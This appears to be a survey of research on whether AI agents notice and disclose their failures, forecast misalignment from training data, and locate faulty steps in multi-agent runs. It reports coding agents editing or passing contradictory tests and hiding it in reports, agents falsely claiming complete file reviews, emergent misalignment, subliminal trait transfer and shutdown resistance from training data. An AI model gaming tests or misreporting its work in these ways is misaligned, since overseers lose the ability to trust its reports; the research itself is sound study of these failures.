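A test that reads only the final report cannot tell them apart. If n is the share of its failures that an agent notices, and d is the share of those that it discloses, then

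share of failures reported = n × d

If one agent notices 90% of its failures and discloses 40% of the ones it notices, and another notices 40% and discloses 90%, both report 36% of their failures. To tell these cases apart, researchers need evidence of what the agent knew, which they usually take from its written reasoning or its answers to direct questions.

### Tests that contradict the specification

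Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, designed 20 small Python tasks in which agents could hardly avoid noticing the problem. Each task had a written specification and five tests. Four tests agreed with the specification and one contradicted it, so no honest solution could pass all five. They told the agent to follow the specification and not to change the test file, and said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed.

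Seven models each made 120 attempts under varying pressure, and only some prompts mentioned a human auditor. Ozer and Nti counted an attempt as cheating if the agent edited the tests or its code passed the contradictory test. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, and they reported the contradiction in 238 of their 240 attempts. The other five models cheated in 467 of their 600 attempts.

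Two language models acting as judges then read the reasoning, code and report from each cheating attempt. The table counts a finding only when both judges agreed on it.

| Model | Cheating attempts | Recognized the conflict | Explained it clearly | Disclosed it at least partly | Misrepresented the code | Knew and did not disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 91 | 19 | 63 | 15 | 32 |
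| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 82 | 30 | 50 | 12 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 78 | 23 | 46 | 10 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 120 | 0 | 17 | 64 | 98 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 83 | 70 | 83 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 467 | 454 | 142 | 259 | 101 | 159 |

The last column covers agents that recognized the conflict and then either said nothing about it or described the code as following the specification. Gemini and Kimi both recognized the conflict every time, but Gemini left it out of most of its reports and Kimi disclosed it in all of them. A test based on final reports would have made Gemini look far worse at diagnosis than Kimi.

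In one task, the model had to write a function that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The specified formula converts 100°C to 212°F, but a faulty test passed only if the result was 210. In one attempt, the summary of GPT-5.6's reasoning includes a possible workaround and the comment that this "feels like cheating". In its report to the user, the model wrote that the code applied the documented formula, kept the tests' "calibration expectation" of 210°F and passed all five tests. Each statement is accurate in a narrow sense, but the report never mentions that 210 is wrong, so a user could easily mistake the calibration for a legitimate feature.

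Such wording also makes disclosure hard to measure. Ozer and Nti originally planned to detect it with a keyword search, which found 95 reports that disclosed the conflict, while the judges found 259.

### What the recognition rate means

The 97% recognition rate (454 of 467) does not generalize to all agent failures, because it covers only attempts that passed the faulty test or edited the test file. An agent that returns 210 for one input and follows the formula for the others practically has to know that the test and the formula disagree, so the sample favors agents that had noticed the conflict. The original fault was also in the test, not in the agent's own work, and the tasks were small enough for the contradiction to be obvious.

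The experiment is more informative about disclosure. Nearly all the cheating agents had recognized the conflict, so differences in what they reported cannot be due to whether they noticed it.

The judges' findings have other limits. Ozer and Nti designed this analysis after reading the transcripts, and no human checked the judges' coding of disclosure. One judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, assessed its own attempts without being told whose they were, but it agreed with the other judge on disclosure in 94% of them. GPT-5.6 and Gemini provide only summaries of their reasoning. An agent may recognize a problem that its summary omits, so the 88% recognition rate for GPT-5.6 is a minimum.

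The instructions were ambiguous too, since they named both the specification and the tests without giving either priority. Some agents treated the tests as the real requirement. In 280 more attempts, Ozer and Nti told all seven models that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable. No model cheated, and the agents reported the conflict in 279 attempts. The models could therefore diagnose and explain this problem, but whether they did so unprompted depended on how each one resolved the ambiguity.

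Asking the models beforehand would not have revealed this. GPT-5.6 and Kimi never chose a shortcut in 200 hypothetical work dilemmas each, but cheated in 86% and 69% of the coding attempts, respectively. The comparison is loose because the dilemmas were different tasks, but it fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models predict their own behaviour too favourably.

### What routine reports leave out

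On ordinary tasks, a report may omit information simply because it is short. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured how much agents knew about their work that readers could not learn from their reports. They drew 4,799 questions from the records of 37 software repairs, covering facts such as failed attempts, remaining risks and decisions. They put the questions to the agent in a separate copy of its session, and to another model that saw different parts of the record.

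| Who answered | Information available | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its own session | 93.6% |
| Another model | The full record | 92.7% |
| Another model | Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| Another model | The instructions and the agent's reports | 52.0% |

In one repair to Django, a framework for building websites, the agent found that a password change could cause a server error for some users instead of logging them out normally. Its progress reports did not convey this. Another model could identify the problem from the full record but not from the reports, so a supervisor relying on the reports would have had no reason to ask about it.

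Most of the missing information was about things the reports mentioned, but without enough detail to answer the question. Two human annotators estimated that these accounted for 55% to 59% of the gap, and that things the reports did not mention at all accounted for 34% to 42%. Rewriting reports from the full record at the same length raised the share of correct answers by only about 8 percentage points.

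The agents' 93.6% also doesn't measure self-diagnosis, because Xu and colleagues drew the questions from facts already in the record and kept only those that a reader of the full record could at least partly answer. An agent can also tell from a specific question where to look. The agents did barely better than another model with the same record, so the result is little evidence of privileged access.

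Models can misreport their work even when asked to account for it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had 12 models review collections of files and report the scope of their review. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, it falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not disclose the gap. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had appeared in the agent's context, so skimmed files counted as read.

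Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Smyth and colleagues compared the agents' reports with records of tool use and deliberately did not judge intent. An agent could have worked out from its context that a file was unread, but it may never have checked its list of files against what it had opened. The rates do not apply to agents' work in general, because the scenarios were designed to be demanding after simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

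In real use, some false reports clearly involve problems that the agent had not found. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to fix missing database tables. It changed the code and assured the user that the tables would now exist. The agent re-examined its work only after the user restarted the server and got the same errors. It then found that its new routine discarded every database command, because each block of commands began with a comment.

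This agent could diagnose the fault once it had evidence of failure, but nothing suggests it had detected the fault when it wrote the report. Its assurance resembles the mistaken confidence Kaddour and colleagues found in agents judging patches. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports from real sessions. That figure includes both problems the agents missed and problems they noticed but didn't disclose, and better reporting habits would fix only the second kind.

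### Training models to confess

Training can discourage models from disclosing problems if admitting a problem earns less reward than claiming success. Researchers at OpenAI proposed a remedy in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After giving its normal answer, the model is asked for a confession, which reports how well it followed its instructions. The confession is rewarded only for honesty and does not affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated in its answer loses no reward by admitting it.

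The method depends on honesty being the easiest way to earn the second reward. The OpenAI team trained a version of GPT-5 and found that it often confessed to misconduct that its main answer had left out, and that training modestly improved its confessions. The evidence that honesty was the easiest route was strongest for serious misconduct. Confession training rewards a model for disclosing what it has recognized, but the agent with the faulty database routine would have had nothing to confess until the user reported the errors.

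OpenAI had earlier used a related approach on its reasoning model o3, which had made false claims about its own actions. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company trained o3 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models they tested came out later, yet their reports were misleading in 93.6% of incomplete reviews. The researchers read ordinary reports and did not ask for a separate confession, so they did not test confession training. Still, the result suggests that honesty about impossible tasks may not carry over to long but feasible ones.

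### Suspicion of honest work

A model can also show signs of failure when nothing is wrong with its work. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of detecting shortcuts in code written by Qwen3-8B. The paper's own detector, HackTrace, reads the model's hidden states while the model writes the code. The other, called a self-report probe, runs after the code is finished. The researchers add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and a fixed answer, "Yes", and a small classifier reads the hidden states at the end of that answer. Despite the probe's name, the model reports nothing in words, so a false alarm does not mean the model said it had taken a shortcut.

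Jiang and colleagues used each detector's score, from 0 to 1, as a penalty in reinforcement learning:

reward = R − λψ

Here R is 1 if the code passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, ψ is the suspicion score, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In one setting with λ = 2, the self-report probe gave honest solutions that passed the tests a mean score of 0.30, while HackTrace gave them 0.007. The penalty therefore reduced their reward of 1 by an average of 0.6 under the probe and about 0.014 under HackTrace.

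Most of the penalty came from low scores spread over many honest solutions, so a mean of 0.30 does not imply that the probe flagged 30% of them. Earlier in the same training, when the mean was about half as high, only 5.6% of honest solutions scored 0.5 or more. The probe could still rank solutions well. In a separate detection test, a version of it reached an AUROC of 0.993 on solutions to the same problem, compared with 0.997 for the full HackTrace detector.

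With λ = 10, the self-report penalty on honest solutions averaged 1.99, about twice the reward for passing. After 360 training steps, the model submitted an empty solution in 90% of test attempts, compared with 21% under HackTrace. This damage was not inherent in this kind of probe, because when the researchers retrained the probe on more complete labels, which also marked failed shortcuts, the model kept producing honest solutions about as often as with HackTrace.

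Written confessions would need the same check for false alarms, because a detection rate alone cannot distinguish a model that recognizes its failures from one that confesses readily whether or not it has failed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patches contain an undisclosed shortcut, and a model confesses to 80 of them. If it also confesses to shortcuts in 20% of the 900 honest patches, it makes 180 false confessions, and only 31% of its confessions are true. If it falsely confessed on only 2% of the honest patches, 82% of its confessions would be true.

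If a model correctly names a specific fault without being prompted, that is good evidence that it diagnosed the fault. A correct answer after a pointed question or a user's complaint is weaker evidence, because the prompt already indicates that something is wrong. A model's silence is not evidence that it failed to notice a fault, as Gemini's reports on the contradictory tests show.

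## Forecasting what training data will do to a model

Fine-tuning can give a model new faults, which developers usually find by testing the model after training. If they could predict the faults from the training data, they could change the data before training. The forecaster is normally a different model from the one they plan to train, so most of the evidence is about how well models predict faults in other models. One experiment also had models forecast the effects of their own training.

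### How a narrow flaw spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect the researchers named emergent misalignment. Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions, such as expressing a wish to harm or control people.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Models became misaligned after training on either kind of wrong answer, but not on the correct ones. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested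 robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Training on the subtly wrong answers, which a reviewer is more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than training on the obviously wrong ones. The scoring may explain some of this difference, because models trained on the obvious errors more often gave absurd answers, which the grader classed as incoherent rather than misaligned.

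Fine-tuning a model on data from one field can have a large effect on its answers to questions outside that field. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned responses to such questions 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training. They found a pattern they call a "toxic persona" in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and suppressing it in the trained models reduced misalignment. Training on bad advice seems to strengthen a general bad character that the model could already represent, which would explain why training on wrong advice about cars affects answers about money.

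This kind of problem has also affected a released model. After deploying Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic found that a dataset of business skills used to train the model had made it more dishonest (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026, *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*).

### A benchmark of training outcomes

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) introduces AlignmentForecastBench, a set of more than 5,000 forecasting questions. For each question, the forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would meaningfully increase a given failure mode. The benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, including sycophancy, deception and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

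Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 answers with one kind of flaw in one field, such as financial predictions that hide their uncertainty. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and GPT-5 checked that each answer contained the flaw and that a safety reviewer would not flag it. Six datasets of accurate questions and answers serve as controls. The other 16 come from two public collections of training examples. The researchers left six of these clean and mixed flawed examples into the other ten, where they make up 10% to 50% of the data.

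They then trained the models and decided for each combination whether the failure had "emerged":

1. The model answers 200 multiple-choice questions about the failure mode, 20 times each, before and after training. Exactly one of the four options shows the failure, and the measured rate is how often the model picks it.
2. The increase must be statistically significant (p < 0.05) in a test that compares each question before and after training.
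3. The increase must also exceed a floor, τ, based on how much the same model changes after harmless training:

τ = μ + Kσ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the change after training on the six control datasets. The researchers chose K for each model so that no more than about 5% of harmless results would pass.

Suppose harmless training raises a model's rate of sycophantic choices by 0.5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and K is 2. The floor is then 1.3 points. A rise from 3% to 4% does not count, but a rise from 3% to 6% does if it is significant. The floor matters because a shift of only half a point can be significant with 200 questions. Some small changes still count because the floor is close to zero for very stable models, but leaving them out barely affected the results.

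For the final test, Chen and colleagues held out the five strongest models and nine datasets, and used only questions that paired a held-out model with a held-out dataset. A developer planning to train a new, stronger model on new data would face the same situation. Without this separation, a forecaster could score well by remembering that a certain dataset was harmful or that a certain model was easily changed. The test has 426 questions, and the failure emerged in 95 of them (22%). The five models, which include GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, are weaker than the newest models that made forecasts.

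### Direct forecasts and self-forecasts

The researchers asked 17 frontier models for the probability that a failure would emerge. The prompt included the definition of the failure, sample test questions, 100 training examples, a description of the target model and the labelling rule. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The researchers also measured balanced accuracy on a version of the test in which half of the failures emerged, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% and Claude Fable 5 scored 51.0%.

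A much simpler forecast did better than all 17 frontier models, with an AUROC of 0.713. It ignores the dataset and scores each failure mode by how often it emerged in earlier training runs. Some failures emerge far more readily than others, and the frontier models' forecasts apparently did not reflect which ones do.

Showing two of the models more training examples did not help, but three models' AUROCs rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76 when they were shown what the same data had done to weaker models. This method requires someone to have already trained the weaker models on that data.

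In a separate test, each target model forecast the effect of its own training, which it might predict better than an outsider if it had privileged access to how it would change. The AUROC was only 0.448, which is below chance but not reliably so, because random guesses on a test of this size would have a standard error of about 0.03. The score also pools forecasts from five models, which may use probabilities differently. The target models were weaker than the outside forecasters, so Chen and colleagues caution that the result may reflect weak forecasting in general rather than a lack of self-knowledge.

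### Splitting the forecast into four parts

The researchers' own method replaces the single judgment with four measurements, all available before the target model is trained:

1. The base rate, α, is how often the failure mode emerged across earlier training runs.
2. The corruption score, γ, comes from reading the data. GPT-5 samples and searches the dataset, usually reading 100 to 200 of its 1,000 examples, and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scores how coherently the data pushes a model toward the failure in question. The researchers average five such scores.
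3. The breadth score, B, is the dataset's highest corruption score for any failure mode. It follows from the persona explanation, since data that strongly suggests one bad trait may encourage others.
4. The prior tendency, b, is how often the target model already picks the misaligned option.

A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, combines them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

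z = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

Each input is measured in standard deviations from its average in the training data. The forecast is 12% when all four inputs are average. It rises to 48% when γ and B are both one standard deviation above average, and to 71% when α is too, meaning that the failure mode is unusually common.

B is calculated from the γ scores, and the correlation between the two is 0.97, so the regression cannot separate their effects. The negative weight on γ therefore does not mean that a stronger push toward a failure makes it less likely. Removing γ left the accuracy almost unchanged.

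| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The same 22% probability every time | 0.5 | 0.173 |
| Base rate of the failure mode only | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| Inkling, an open model fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four measurements | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Four measurements and logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.134 |

When its prompt included the four measurements, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the outcomes almost as well as the regression did, so most of decomposition's improvement in ranking comes from the measurements. Its probabilities were still less accurate than predicting 22% every time. The regression's weight for each measurement was fitted to 2,336 past outcomes, while GPT-5.6 Sol had to estimate how much each one mattered without that data. It also lacked the numerical threshold for counting a failure, which a developer could calculate only by running the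 six harmless training runs.

Reading the data can help a developer choose between datasets, which the base rate cannot do because it is the same for every dataset for a given failure mode. Within a failure mode, the average AUROC was 0.70 using only the base rate and the model's prior tendency, and about 0.80 with the content scores added.

The method is much weaker at telling models apart. For a given dataset and failure mode, only b differs between target models, and its effect is small. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is. But the model matters too. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that models broadly agreed about which training examples were harmful, but the most influential examples differed between model families and sizes. It may be possible to measure the model better, since Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found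 in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's internal activity on test prompts before fine-tuning could predict detailed alignment scores afterwards.

### Using the forecasts to remove training examples

A forecast would be most useful if it helped a developer repair the dataset. Chen and colleagues built a loop that forecasts the risk of each failure, has a model remove examples that show the risky behaviours, and repeats until no risk exceeds its normal level.

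They first tested the forecasts on a mixture in which they knew which examples were flawed. One classifier found 2% of the sandbagging examples without forecast information and 21% with it. Most of that gain remained when they compared the 21% with the 9% found by a classifier with more neutral instructions.

They then filtered 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public training dataset, and trained several models on what remained. The loop removed 244 conversations, so the researchers also tried removing 244 at random. The table shows how many percentage points training added to the rate of misaligned choices, averaged over 15 failure modes.

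| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Filtering reduced the added misalignment in all three models, but removing conversations at random worked better for GPT-4.1. The researchers consider half-point shifts too small to matter, and only Qwen3.5-4B improved by clearly more than that.

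Multiple-choice answers are also only a proxy for what a model does in conversation, so the researchers used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model holds long conversations with the target and another scores how concerning the target's behaviour is, from 1 to 10. The average score was 2.82 for the original GPT-4.1, 2.95 after training on unfiltered data and 2.91 after training on filtered data. The difference of 0.04 between the filtered and unfiltered versions is indistinguishable from zero.

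This was a weak test of filtering, because GPT-4.1 had gained only about a tenth of a point on the multiple-choice questions. When the researchers made 10% of the UltraChat data sycophantic, filtering cut the added misalignment by 26% on Qwen3.5-4B and 59% on Nemotron-3 Super. They measured those reductions with multiple-choice questions too, so filtering remains unproven in open conversation.

### Simulating training inside the model

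Reading is not the only way to examine a dataset. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, run the data through the untrained target model and use the model's internal activity to simulate the effect of training. They record the hidden state hᵢ at the end of each of n training examples and take the average:

h = (1/n) Σ hᵢ

They then add this average to the model's activity a while it answers test questions, with a strength s:

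a′ = a + s·h

The changed answers are the forecast. In the main experiment, the training data raised or lowered a preference for something without mentioning it. The figures show how often Qwen3-14B named each thing as its favourite.

| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
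| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o, which read the examples, detected any of these biases. The simulation was close for pandas and the United Kingdom, but it greatly underestimated the change for Reagan and predicted the wrong direction for New York. The researchers reported the best result over a range of strengths, so some of the accuracy may come from that choice.

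The method correctly predicted that each of four datasets would make the model comply with more unsafe requests. However, it predicted larger increases for the two instruction-following datasets, when the two code datasets had the larger effects. It can therefore be used to flag datasets that make a model less safe, but it was not reliable for choosing the safest one.

The simulation took about 450 seconds of computing time for the panda data, compared with 2,519 seconds for fine-tuning. It requires access to a model's hidden states, so an outside developer cannot use it on a closed model such as GPT-4.1. Chen and colleagues' method needs only the data and the target model's answers.

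### Datasets built to surprise

Researchers had found only dozens of datasets with unexpected side effects, too few for a thorough test of forecasting. Ye and colleagues automated the search and produced 6,575. One of their methods works like selective breeding:

1. A language model writes short descriptions of possible datasets, and another turns each description into about 150 training examples.
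2. The researchers fine-tune a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the examples and measure a target behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or encouraging drunk driving.
3. Other models judge whether the data looks ordinary and whether its side effect is hard to predict.
4. The best descriptions survive, and the language model makes small changes to them for the next round.

Stronger judges not used in the search then checked the candidates from all four methods. One of the resulting datasets contains everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

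Most of the side effects found in the small model also appeared in other models. When the researchers trained five other models on each dataset, 72% of the datasets raised the behaviour in all five. The share fell to 53% for datasets whose effect none of the judges had predicted. Effects that are harder to predict from the data may therefore depend more on the model being trained.

Twenty-one machine-learning researchers also chose, from eight behaviours, one they expected a dataset to cause. Many datasets caused several, so there are two ways to score the answers.

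| Who predicted | Named any behaviour the dataset caused | Named the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The 86% figure overstates how well GPT-5.6 Sol predicts. When it missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets happened to cause. Anyone who gave that answer for every dataset would have beaten the human researchers. The results for the intended behaviour are better evidence, and GPT-5.6 Sol is well ahead on those too.

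The difference between the tasks may explain why the same model succeeded here but scored 48.8% on AlignmentForecastBench. To choose among eight behaviours, participants only had to compare them, and they knew that each dataset caused at least one. Forecasting whether a failure will emerge also requires estimating how large the effect will be.

Some side effects did not recur when Ye and colleagues repeated the training, so no forecaster could be right every time. Many of the effects were also modest, and 150 examples is far fewer than developers use.

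### When reading the data reveals nothing

Subliminal learning is the hardest case for a forecaster that works by reading the training data. Alex Cloud and colleagues first described it in 2025, and Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) summarize the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love owls and have it write sequences of numbers. They remove anything that refers to owls, then fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the numbers. The student then tends to prefer owls.

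The information can lie in how often numbers appear. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced each number with a random draw from the numbers the teacher tended to start with. These artificial sequences kept 40% to 92% of the effect in small models. A reader could study every line and find nothing, because no line has a meaning related to the trait. Numbers can also transmit more complex behaviour. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students trained on data that contained neither names nor French learned to switch to French after a woman's name.

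Blank and colleagues explain how this happens. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's hidden states in a consistent direction, which they measured by subtraction, much as Lindsey did for the concepts he injected. The shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. Training the student to imitate those numbers shifts its hidden states in a similar direction, which also represents a liking for owls in the student. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the effect almost disappeared.

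The transfer works mainly when teacher and student start from the same model, because other models represent owls differently. The same file of numbers can therefore change one model and leave another unaffected. This limits forecasts based only on the file, since they must be the same for both models.

Researchers can still predict the effect of training if they have access to the model. Blank and colleagues added the shift for each of 16 animals directly to an untrained model. The more this changed the model's stated preference for an animal, the more the student acquired that preference in training (correlation 0.75 for Qwen2.5-7B). Adding the shift had no effect for four of the animals, and training had no effect for those four either.

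That test requires knowing which trait to look for. A developer with only the numbers would have to find the trait first, although *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work that recovered a teacher's trait from its data by an automated search over prompts. Even knowing the teacher's trait may not be enough to forecast what the student will learn, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can acquire a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own.

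### Repairing failures after training

Instead of forecasting, developers can train the model, measure its failures and correct them. This can be quick when the cause is simple. After training on insecure code made a model misaligned, Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment by training it on 200 harmless examples.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find such repairs. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one of ten failures, such as deception, sycophancy or compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, received its scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents could not use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

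For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

c = (score after training − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n). A method that closes 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 36% on another scores 48% overall. If it makes no progress on one of them, its score is zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving on only one benchmark.

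The best method reduced all ten failures on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the repairs also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In Petri's open-ended conversations, the repaired models did better than the originals on almost every failure. The behavioural evidence for these repairs is stronger than that for forecast-based filtering, although the two projects had different aims and models.

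The agents' methods also outperformed proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had proposals. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their proposals, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. A monitoring model found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but none of these attempts became a reported result.

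In an early trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The score covers only the ten failures Sonnet 5 was trying to correct.

This kind of repair requires someone to notice the failure and build a test for it, and Anthropic noticed the dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7 only after release. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that automated research on hard-to-check problems could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers falsely confident that a model is safe.

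Chen, Wen and Kirchner propose training a forecaster to predict new or rare failures from a model's training setup and the failures of earlier versions. The existing forecaster cannot do this because it gives probabilities only for the 16 failure modes on its list. Its breadth score might indicate that a dataset is dangerous without identifying the failure. Chen and colleagues suggest testing this by leaving some failure modes out of the forecaster's training and checking whether it still flags the datasets that cause them.

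## Finding the step at which an agent's run went wrong

Failure attribution is the task of naming the step, or the agent in a team, that caused an attempt already known to have failed to go wrong. A conventional program often stops with an error message at the point where it fails, but an agent can keep working for a long time after a mistake. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) gives the example of an agent that misunderstands an instruction in its first step, which goes unnoticed until the agent gets stuck in an infinite loop.

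### The decisive step

Suppose three agents work together to find a town's average July rainfall from 2015 to 2019.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for the five July figures |
| 2 | Searcher | Opens the right table but copies the June column |
| 3 | Searcher | Confirms that the figures are in millimetres |
| 4 | Searcher | Passes the figures to the coder |
| 5 | Coder | Runs a program to average them, which crashes because of a typing error |
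| 6 | Coder | Fixes the typing error and gets 48 mm |
| 7 | Planner | Reports 48 mm, when the right answer is 71 mm |

The crash at step 5 is the most visible error, but the coder fixed it at once, and the answer would still have been 48 mm without it. The planner's final report is wrong only because it repeats the result it received. If the searcher had copied the July column at step 2, the same later steps would have produced the right answer. The error at step 2 is therefore the decisive error, meaning the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed.

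Agent-level accuracy is the share of failed runs for which a method identifies the right agent, and step-level accuracy is the share for which it identifies the exact step. A method that chose step 4 here would have the right agent but the wrong step. The two measures can differ widely. Suppose the searcher causes 60% of a system's failures and takes six steps in every run. A method that always selects the searcher and picks one of its steps at random would score 60% for agents and 10% for steps. A developer using this method would learn that the searcher is unreliable, but not that it reads the wrong column.

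### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first widely used test of whether models can find the step at which an agent's run went wrong. It contains 184 failed trajectories from 127 multi-agent systems, and human annotators labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each trajectory. An algorithm assembled the agent teams for 126 of the trajectories, which have at most ten steps each. The other 58 come from a hand-crafted system and have an average of 52 steps and a maximum of 130.

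The researchers asked language models for the decisive step in three ways:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole trajectory and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops when it judges that the decisive error has occurred.
- **Binary search:** the model says which half of the trajectory contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

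A model that checks a trajectory one step at a time has to judge each step before seeing its consequences. In a binary search, the model repeatedly chooses which half of the remaining steps contains the error, and it can't recover from a wrong choice. A 32-step trajectory takes five choices, so a model that is right 85% of the time at each would find the faulty step in only 44% of trajectories.

In 2025, the best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases, but the highest step-level accuracy of any method was 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing. None of the three methods was clearly best. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues repeated them with GPT-4o in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). Binary search had the highest step accuracy on the algorithm-generated trajectories (22.2%) but the lowest on the hand-crafted ones (4.6%).

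In the original study, GPT-4o was both a judge and the model behind the agents in the algorithm-generated trajectories, so some of the runs it diagnosed came from copies of itself. Those scores cannot show whether a model is better or worse at diagnosing its own runs than another model's. Testing that would require two models to attempt the same tasks and then each judge both sets of failures. *RiddleBench* compared how well a model found its own errors and another model's, but only on logic puzzles.

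### Structured search and newer models

Later work improved the scores by giving models a procedure to follow, as in *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), and by using stronger models. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for several frontier models. All these models judged other systems' trajectories. Each cell shows agent accuracy and then step accuracy on Who&When.

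| Model and method | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, asked directly | 59.5% / 21.9% | 37.9% / 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, asked directly | 51.1% / 38.8% | 50.0% / 18.9% |
| FALAT with MiniMax 2.5 | 68.0% / 46.0% | 66.3% / 25.9% |
| FALAT with DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.7% / 38.0% | 73.0% / 29.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 65.1% / 52.4% | 67.9% / 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 61.9% / 46.0% | 78.6% / 39.3% |
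| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 66.7% / 50.8% | 82.1% / 35.7% |

FALAT treats attribution as a search through the dependencies between steps:

1. A language model reads the question, the agents' roles and tools, and the wrong answer, but none of the steps in between. It writes down how the task should have gone and what was likely to go wrong. Because the agents' mistaken reasoning can look consistent from the inside, FALAT keeps it out of this stage.
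2. The model summarizes the trajectory at three levels of detail and picks out suspicious steps.
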